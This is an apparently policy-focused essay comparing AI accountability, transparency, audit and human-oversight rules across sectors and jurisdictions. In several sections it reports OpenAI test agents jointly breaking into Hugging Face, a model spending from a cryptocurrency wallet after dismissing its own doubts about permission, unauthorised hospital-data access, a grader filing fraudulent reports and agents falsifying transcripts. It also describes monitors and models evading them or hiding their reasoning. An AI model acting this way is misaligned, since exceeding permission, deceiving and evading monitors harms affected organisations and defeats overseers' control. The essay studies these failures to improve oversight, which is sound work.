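The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and lead to changes in how it designs its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs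 testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026).

The FTC has no special powers over AI laboratories, but it enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can therefore compare what a company told customers about safety with what the company knew. A laboratory that had promised little would be harder to accuse of deception, even if its agents had done the same damage. To prove unfairness, the FTC would generally have to show substantial injury to consumers, and neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia is a typical consumer.

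OpenAI is clearly the organisation that must answer for the break-ins. It both developed and used the agents, so it cannot blame a customer as Workday blames employers. Finding a responsible person is harder. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June did not design it, and the leaders who could have suspended all such tests did not understand what the agents were doing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on who is responsible for managing risk, but no regulator approves those people or can ban them, whereas British regulators can do both with senior bankers. Criminal hacking laws offer little help, because they generally require someone to have intended the break-in.

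### Overseeing hundreds of agents

Approving every action in advance is the strictest form of human oversight, but it is impractical with this many agents. If 700 agents each take one action a minute, they take about a million actions a day. A person who needs 30 seconds to check each one can check 960 in an eight-hour shift, so the company would need about 1,050 people a day. The agents would also spend much of their time waiting for approval. American supervisors left agents out of their guidance on bank models, so even banks, which are used to checking their software, have little detailed advice on overseeing agents.

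In the Hugging Face attack, the danger came from what hundreds of agents did together. One agent might ask a question, another post a file, and a third download public data. An approver who saw only one of these steps would have little reason to refuse it, so adding reviewers would not solve the problem.

A company can still require approval for a few important actions, such as spending money or using a password that nobody gave the agent. This might have prevented the payment from the cryptocurrency wallet, if the payment could not go through without a person's approval. In its reasoning, the model raised doubts about whether it had permission and then dismissed them, so a rule that relied on the agent to request approval would probably have failed.

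For everything else, companies increasingly use a monitoring model that reads what each agent does and writes, and alerts a person when something looks wrong. Suppose 100 of the million daily actions are harmful, and the monitor flags 95 of them along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. That would produce about 1,095 alerts a day, which a dozen people could check at five minutes each. Approving every action would take more than a thousand people.

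The arrangement moves the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop", with software selecting what the human sees. In this example, five harmful actions a day would never reach a human reviewer. More than nine in ten alerts would be false alarms, so staff could learn to dismiss alerts. The monitor would also need to compare agents to detect a joint plan.

Software used to supervise AI can have the same faults as the AI. In the hospital data case, an automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. In OpenAI's most recent published case, from 6 October, a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation. Forlini reports that OpenAI responded to the hospital data case and other incidents by extending its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic.

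People also need to know when they must act on an alert. On 27 June the alert worked and staff traced it to the right test, but they let the test continue. A written rule could have required them to suspend any test in which agents that should have been isolated were communicating. Staff would then not have had to judge under pressure whether the behaviour was dangerous or merely odd.

### When the reasoning is no longer visible

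Much of what people know about these incidents comes from the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. METR's investigators used it to find out why agents had joined the attack. It also showed that the model with the cryptocurrency wallet was unsure whether it had permission. A list of actions alone would have shown only a payment, which investigators might have taken for a simple error.

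The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that models' visible reasoning is becoming less dependable for monitoring them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* found that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A monitor could therefore read a complete transcript and find nothing suspicious because the model never wrote down the important step.

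The institute also tested a monitor that saw only agents' actions, an approach a company might adopt. Recent models evaded it more often when they had been told to escape from weak simulated environments, and the institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Because the models were instructed to escape, these tests show what they can do, not how often they would try it unprompted.

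Losing written reasoning would affect audits as well as live supervision. An investigator can use it a month later to distinguish a misunderstanding from a deliberate attempt to cheat, which call for different remedies. Without it, the investigator would have to rerun the model in similar situations to infer its motives. METR could not rerun the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

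Even complete transcripts are useful only if agents cannot change them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had deliberately falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, though all the examples were small and easy to spot. They saw no agent succeed in editing its stored transcript afterwards, but could not rule this out. Laboratories could make transcripts more trustworthy by copying each entry, as the agent produces it, to a separate system that no agent can reach, and by preserving the model so that an outside investigator can question it.

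## What stays the same and what changes, principle by principle

The table shows how each of the eight cases applied the four principles. Entries for cases that covered several countries or systems describe only the main arrangement.

| Case | Accountability: who answers to whom | Transparency: who learns what | Auditability: who checks, and against what | Human oversight: what people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
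| EU AI Act (CV screening) | The provider and the deployer, to national authorities | The deployer gets instructions, and applicants get notice and an explanation | The provider checks itself against general requirements | The deployer's staff can override or stop the tool |
| American bank credit models | The bank, to its supervisor and to applicants who sue | Examiners see the whole model, and applicants get the main reasons for a refusal | Validators compare predictions with repayments | Validators challenge the model, and loan officers may decide cases |
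| Exempt software that advises American doctors | The doctor, to the courts | The doctor sees the basis for each recommendation | The regulator requires no outside check | The doctor reviews each recommendation |
| Utah's prescription renewals | Doctronic, to a state office that can end the pilot | The office gets monthly reports, and pharmacists see that AI renewed the drug | Doctronic's doctors compare renewals with their own judgement, with no pass mark | Doctors approve every renewal at first, and would later check only a sample |
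| New York City's hiring law | The employer, to a city agency | The public gets impact ratios, and candidates get notice | An auditor whom the employer or vendor chooses applies a set formula with no minimum result | Recruiters' judgement can take software outside the law |
| Robodebt | The department, to a tribunal case by case and later to a public inquiry | Recipients got a demand without its basis | The Ombudsman investigated, but officials withheld documents | Staff no longer investigated each case |
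| Driverless cars and aircraft | The manufacturer or operator, to a safety regulator | Regulators get safety evidence and incident data, and pilots get short warnings | Authorities examine a safety case or the learning process | People take over, supervise remotely or have no role |
| AI agents at OpenAI | OpenAI, to whichever authority can find a legal basis | The public gets the cases OpenAI chooses to publish | Outside researchers examine what OpenAI shows them, with no criteria to pass | Staff respond to alerts from monitoring software |

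The five questions (who must act, for whom, about what, when and with what consequence) help show how much each principle's meaning changes down its column.

### Accountability

In all eight cases, accountability requires a named party to answer to a forum with power. But the party may be a provider, a deployer or a licensed professional, and the forum may be a regulator, a court or a public inquiry.

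The timing of scrutiny also changes, mainly because some harms are easier to undo than others. A bank can reconsider a refused loan, so a supervisor can reasonably examine the lending model after the bank starts using it. Nobody can undo a fatal crash, so aviation regulators have good reason to demand evidence before an aircraft carries passengers.

Few of the failures happened because nobody knew which organisation was responsible. Nobody disputed which department ran Robodebt or, once OpenAI had come forward, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. More often, the body holding the organisation to account had limited powers or made little use of them. The Australian tribunal could cancel only one debt at a time, New York's agency rarely looked for violations, and California has had to rely partly on the old doctrine of public nuisance to sue OpenAI.

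This weakness is widespread. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on what they found. In Bovens's terms, a body without that power can ask questions and pass judgement but cannot impose consequences.

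### Transparency

Transparency varies more across sectors than accountability does, because the information to provide depends on who will use it. That person may be a pilot with seconds to decide, an accident investigator, a borrower who was refused a loan, or a bank examiner.

The British government's white paper on AI calls for "appropriate transparency and explainability". *Ethics in Action* (2024), a report by the technology trade association techUK, explains that the detail should match the risk. This helps an organisation decide how much to explain, but not to whom. A hospital could follow this guidance by giving its doctors a thorough account of a high-risk system while telling patients nothing.

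Audiences also differ in whether they can enforce disclosure. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a duty that an agency owes within its own chain of command from a right that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina's framework for responsible AI use directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency failed to tell a benefits claimant that software had flagged her claim, she could not use the framework to force it to. By contrast, an American borrower can sue a lender that fails to give proper reasons.

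### Auditability

Records are the part of auditability that changes least. In nearly every case, an examiner would want to know which version of the system ran, what information it received, what it produced, what any person did in response, and when. Such a log would help explain a refused loan, a collision or an AI agent's break-in. The details still vary, since a car's recorder must save images from the seconds around a crash, which would be meaningless for a credit score.

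An examiner's access depends on its legal powers. A bank supervisor can demand documents, whereas METR saw only what OpenAI had agreed to show it. Examiners also differ in how independent they are, and payment is only one reason. New York's auditors work for clients who can hire a different auditor next year. METR took no money from OpenAI but still depended on its goodwill.

Audit criteria differ the most. The New York audit compares selection rates, a bank compares predicted with actual defaults, and METR had to answer questions without a standard to apply. Verma and colleagues point out that auditors of finance and healthcare have established tools and measures, while those for AI auditing are still being developed.

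*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the AI auditing company Eticas, describes a four-layer method meant to separate the common parts of an audit from the sector-specific ones. Every audit uses the same overall process, and every system of a given type, such as a language model, starts with the same tests. A sector annex adjusts the tests where necessary, and the auditor adapts them to the particular system.

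In a worked example of Eticas's grading, testers checked whether an early version of GPT-4 would reveal email addresses entered earlier in the conversation. It revealed none when they simply asked. After they showed it one example of a model leaking an address, it revealed addresses in 51% of trials, and after three examples, in 84%. The three results average 45%, but Eticas grades the worst one, so the model got an E, the lowest grade.

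A hospital and a shop could both use this test and still need different pass marks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say that in regulated settings a single leak may be serious whatever the rate. Even for one risk, Eticas uses different thresholds. It puts a leak rate of 30% in its most severe band if the model memorised the data during training, but the band starts at 60% if a user supplied the data. The company keeps most of its other thresholds private, which makes its grades harder for outsiders to check.

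### The four jobs of human oversight

Human oversight changes more than the other principles because even its purpose varies. In the eight cases, people did four different jobs.

| Job | Example | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Approving outputs | A doctor approves each AI renewal in Utah's first phase | The share of wrong outputs that the person catches |
| Supervising a process | Staff respond to alerts about hundreds of AI agents | How soon they notice a fault and stop the system |
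| Producing evidence | Utah's doctors record how often they agree with the AI | Whether independent reviewers with fuller information reach the same results |
| Taking a system out of regulation | An employer gives other criteria as much weight as the software's score | How often people's judgement changes the result |

One person may do two of these jobs, and the jobs can conflict. Doctronic's reviewers, for instance, approve renewals and also produce evidence. The evidence is more useful if a doctor decides on a renewal before seeing the AI's recommendation, but seeing it first makes quick approval easier.

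*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective if it makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. This definition is broad enough to cover both approval and supervision. Oversight can happen in real time, as when a radiologist corrects a report, or over weeks, as when a designer notices that a model's accuracy is falling and retrains it. A compliance officer who orders the retraining is also an overseer. By this definition, a recruiter who always follows the software's score is not an effective overseer, even if their presence satisfies the law.

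Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of ambition for human oversight. A person may only have to take over when the system fails, may have to catch its errors, or may have to work with it well enough that the two together outperform either alone. The AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively", but does not specify which level this means. A driver who responds to a takeover request meets the lowest level, but a doctor who met only that level, relying on the software until it crashed, would be dangerous.

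### Oversight as an exemption

Four of the rules in the earlier cases reduce or remove other duties when a person is sufficiently involved.

| Rule | What human involvement can remove | How much involvement the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| US law on clinical decision support | Regulation as a medical device | The developer must enable the doctor to review the basis for the advice |
| New York City's hiring law | The bias audit and the notices | Another criterion must count at least as much as the score, and the score must not overrule other conclusions |
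| The GDPR on "solely automated" decisions | The special safeguards for such decisions | A person must have real influence on the result |
| The AI Act on AI-generated text | The label telling readers that AI wrote it | Someone must review the text, and a person or organisation must take editorial responsibility |

Such exemptions can be sensible. If a doctor really makes the decision, a regulator has less reason to examine every program the doctor consults. But they also give companies a reason to add a person whether or not that person improves anything.

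A company can arrange its product to fall under the lighter rule, which Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call regulatory arbitrage in *Humans in the Loop*. The team behind Sepsis Watch, a warning system at Duke University, worked with regulators to make sure it qualified as decision support rather than a diagnostic device. The FDA's current guidance treats sepsis alarms as devices, so a company that relies on an exemption may later lose it. Crootof and colleagues also point out that the American rule depends on what the designer intends, even though the software could work just as well with nobody reviewing its advice.

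They describe two further incentives to keep a person involved. A developer is less likely to be liable for a wrong diagnosis if a doctor had the final say. IDx-DR diagnoses patients without a doctor, so its developer carries malpractice insurance. A government agency can also make its decisions harder to challenge by giving a person the final say. Teachers in Houston could not find out how an algorithm had rated their work, and they won a case on that ground. The school district might have had a stronger defence if an official had made the final judgement, even one who understood the algorithm no better than the teachers.

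The European rules protect people somewhat better. Official guidance on the GDPR requires the review to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The exemption for AI-generated text leaves readers with somebody to hold responsible. Neither the FDA nor New York's agency routinely measures how often people change the software's result, so neither can easily tell whether a person is making the decision or just signing it.

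### How the principles depend on each other

A company can formally satisfy one principle and still give people little protection. A New York employer may publish a bias audit, but a candidate who reads it cannot check the underlying data. Readers of OpenAI's published cases are similarly limited in what they can check.

Disclosure can also build trust before people have any way to challenge a decision, a risk Gaikwad and colleagues call "legitimacy before protection". In North Carolina, they found that duties to make the state's own AI systems visible to officials were already in force, while the AI-specific ways for residents to challenge and correct decisions were still advisory. They have not shown that residents trust the state more as a result, but propose this as a hypothesis to test.

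People who never learn that AI influenced a decision are unlikely to appeal on that basis. In 2024 the US government told federal agencies to give people notice of AI use, a chance to opt out, human review and a right of appeal. The instructions that replaced these in April 2025 kept appeals and human oversight but dropped notice and opting out.

Human reviewers without power may also take the blame for a system that other people chose. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The three companies that produced the system blamed the operators, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The two officers should have investigated more carefully, but they had not decided to buy such an inaccurate system.

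*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that many failures of human-in-the-loop arrangements are outside the reviewer's control, and that the law should avoid making the reviewer a scapegoat. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an effective overseer must be in a position to bear moral responsibility and have fitting intentions. A reviewer with no time to read the file and no authority to reject the result would not be in that position, so a law that holds the reviewer responsible blames the wrong person.

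Adding another reviewer does not necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse, which could happen if each expected the other to act. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the people who operate AI products to those who create them, and identifies contracts that limit liability as one obstacle. Doctronic's attempt to cap damages is an example.

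### Mittelstadt on principles without a profession

Critics have also questioned whether shared principles are a good starting point at all. Many AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that AI development lacks four things that make those principles work in medicine:

- **A common aim.** Doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first, while developers in private companies answer mainly to shareholders.
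- **A professional history.** Medicine revised its standards after abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Developers come from many fields and have no comparable account of good practice.
- **Methods for applying principles.** Hospitals have ethics committees and a body of earlier cases, but developers often have to work out for themselves what "fair" requires.
- **Accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose their licence, whereas most software engineers do not need one.

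Without these, Mittelstadt argues, agreement on principles hides political and moral disagreements that appear only when someone applies the principles. He expected different sectors to derive conflicting requirements from the same principles. Human oversight is a clear example, because some rules require it and others grant an exemption when it is present.

Mittelstadt also cites a review of research on professional codes of ethics. A code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation enforced it and made it part of its culture.

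The best reply is that principles are not enough but can be a starting point for something more specific. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) builds them into a structured argument, much like a safety case. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI ethics principles to practices*, describe how an independent board could turn principles into criteria for defence systems. Such methods would fill one of the gaps Mittelstadt identified, though a developer could still ignore them if nobody enforced them.

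Principles can also influence decisions that no rule covers. A doctor who cares about patients' autonomy, and not only about getting a consent form signed, will try to make sure they understand the treatment. Developers could come to care in the same way about whether people understand the explanations they are given, but this would take time and depend on what the developers' employers reward.

The law has filled some of the gaps since 2019. Mittelstadt wrote that a principled approach could count as a success if AI ethics led to a unified regulatory framework with clear duties towards users. According to Verma and colleagues, the European expert group's ethics guidelines laid the groundwork for the AI Act, which imposes binding duties and penalties. But the Act does not require a software company to put a job applicant's interests first, as a doctor must put a patient's.

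The comparison may also overstate how strong accountability is in medicine. Doctors with AI training still followed wrong advice, and Utah's licensing division agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being named on an AI renewal. Medicine's accountability weakened when AI took over part of the work. Mittelstadt anticipated this problem, found it odd that governments license professionals but not the people who build systems to replace them, and suggested considering licences for developers of high-risk systems. Utah's draft law would instead make the company liable as a healthcare provider, so there would be no need to decide which of its many engineers need a licence.

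### Green on oversight that legitimises flawed systems

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that most evidence suggests they cannot do so reliably.

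Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode software recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number of people in detention. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The police and judges had real discretion, but it did not improve their decisions.

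Green's second argument is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it reassures the public and helps agencies defend systems they should not use. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because judges have no reason to use a score that must not change any sentence, and if it may change some, the court still has to ask whether it is accurate and fair enough.

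Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in a public report and show by experiment that staff could oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments similarly need the city council's approval to use surveillance technology.

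The algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. A reliable algorithm could make routine decisions largely by itself, while an unreliable one should have no part in decisions that need a lot of discretion. In other cases, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm helped them. The Australian tool that sets older people's home support would be hard to justify on this basis if staff cannot override it, because people's needs at home vary widely.

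The strongest reply is that poor oversight can often be improved. Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight fails easily, but they set out conditions that an organisation can check in advance. Overseers need the right information and the ability to notice and interpret it. They also need the skill and authority to intervene, and a practical way to do so. The trial in which nudges helped doctors resist ChatGPT's errors supports the view that design matters. Crootof and colleagues likewise want regulators to address the whole system of person and machine, because adding a person does not automatically combine the strengths of both.

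Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Green uses "human oversight" to mean judgement at the moment of a single decision. Gaube and colleagues also include the work of designers and compliance officers, some of which Green would probably call institutional. The two sides still disagree about the burden of proof. Gaube and colleagues' template helps an organisation describe its oversight and find weaknesses, but a completed template does not show how many errors the staff catch. Green would keep the algorithm out of use until experiments had shown that oversight works. That requirement seems right at least where human involvement removes other protections, because the person affected would otherwise bear the risk that oversight fails.

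Green's second argument still holds if oversight improves, because good reviewers cannot make an unjust or unlawful system acceptable. Checking Robodebt's arithmetic, for example, would not have made its debts lawful. The public report that Green proposes might have exposed the fault, but only if officials had written it honestly. The proposal is also hard to apply to private companies, which have no voters to consult. Their nearest equivalent is probably a regulator's approval before use, as in aviation.

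### One law for AI or separate rules for each sector

The first argument for cross-sector rules is that they give people at least some protection where sector regulation has gaps. Banks and airlines had strong regulators before they used AI, but rejected job applicants and people on benefits often had nobody who could examine a whole system. A general law can also give companies that sell to many industries a common vocabulary, which would help because "Level 3" means one thing for a car and another for an aircraft.

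General-purpose models strengthen the argument. Schwab and colleagues point out that the capabilities a model acquires in training carry over to every product built on it. For example, decisions about training data and safety measures determine whether a model can produce sexual images of children. A bank supervisor who examined the same model as a tool for summarising loan files would have no reason to test for this.

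Few countries have filled this gap. In the 20 jurisdictions, four out of five of the bodies responsible had their mandates before general-purpose AI became a concern. The duties mostly applied to organisations that use or distribute AI, such as platforms and supervised firms. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

The main argument for sector rules is that regulators need expertise in the sector they oversee. An examiner who understands loan defaults may know nothing about runway lighting. Sectors also have their own liability rules, such as those for malpractice claims against doctors or the British rule that a driverless car's insurer pays the victim first. A general AI law that ignored these rules could leave people unsure whom to sue. The harms also differ by sector. Waiting for human approval would be reasonable for a mortgage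 but could be dangerous in a cockpit.

*Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) makes a philosophical version of this argument, criticising the habit of treating AI as a new moral territory that needs its own principles. Hospitals and courts already have norms about confidentiality, consent and fair procedure, which still apply when they use software. Robodebt supports this view, because the department did not need a new AI principle to know that it had to establish a debt before collecting it.

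The United Kingdom has tried to combine the two approaches. Its white paper set out five principles for every sector: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Existing regulators decide how to apply them. Neither human oversight nor auditability is on the list, so each regulator can decide whether its sector needs a human in the loop. techUK welcomed the approach, though its members are technology companies, which may well prefer flexible principles to new legal duties.

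Defence shows how a sector can develop the general principles further. The Ministry of Defence has its own list, which includes human-centricity, responsibility and understanding. The technology company Kainos held workshops on how each principle might apply to experimental military systems, including what could happen if someone used a system outside its intended setting. According to techUK, the results typically influenced how the teams tested the systems. Mittelstadt thought general principles could not replace this kind of detailed work. However, the account comes from the industry and does not show whether the systems became safer.

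The British approach works best where a regulator already has knowledge and power, as in banking and road vehicles. It works less well in the gaps between regulators, where a principle of contestability is little use to someone who cannot find a body with the power to hear the complaint. The parliamentary human rights committee found in September 2026 that some people could not get redress.

The European approach also has difficulties. The AI Act's main duties are behind schedule, partly because technical standards are missing. The EU is also moving machinery out of the Act's direct requirements, which leaves more to sector rules at the same time as the British committee wants a stronger general law.

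Schwab and colleagues also discuss the policy writer Anton Leicht's more sceptical view that countries without leading AI developers can achieve more by governing how organisations use models. Such countries cannot license or tax the developers, and the United States may resist foreign rules on its companies. This is a good reason to give sector regulators enough staff and legal power. But stronger sector regulators do not help when a model causes harm before anyone uses it in a regulated sector, as OpenAI's agents did during testing.

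If general and sector rules both apply, a company may have to prove the same thing twice. Lawmakers can reduce this duplication, as the EU did by letting banks keep AI logs with their other financial records. A gap that neither set of rules covers is harder to repair afterwards, because a person harmed may have no regulator to complain to and no right to see the evidence.
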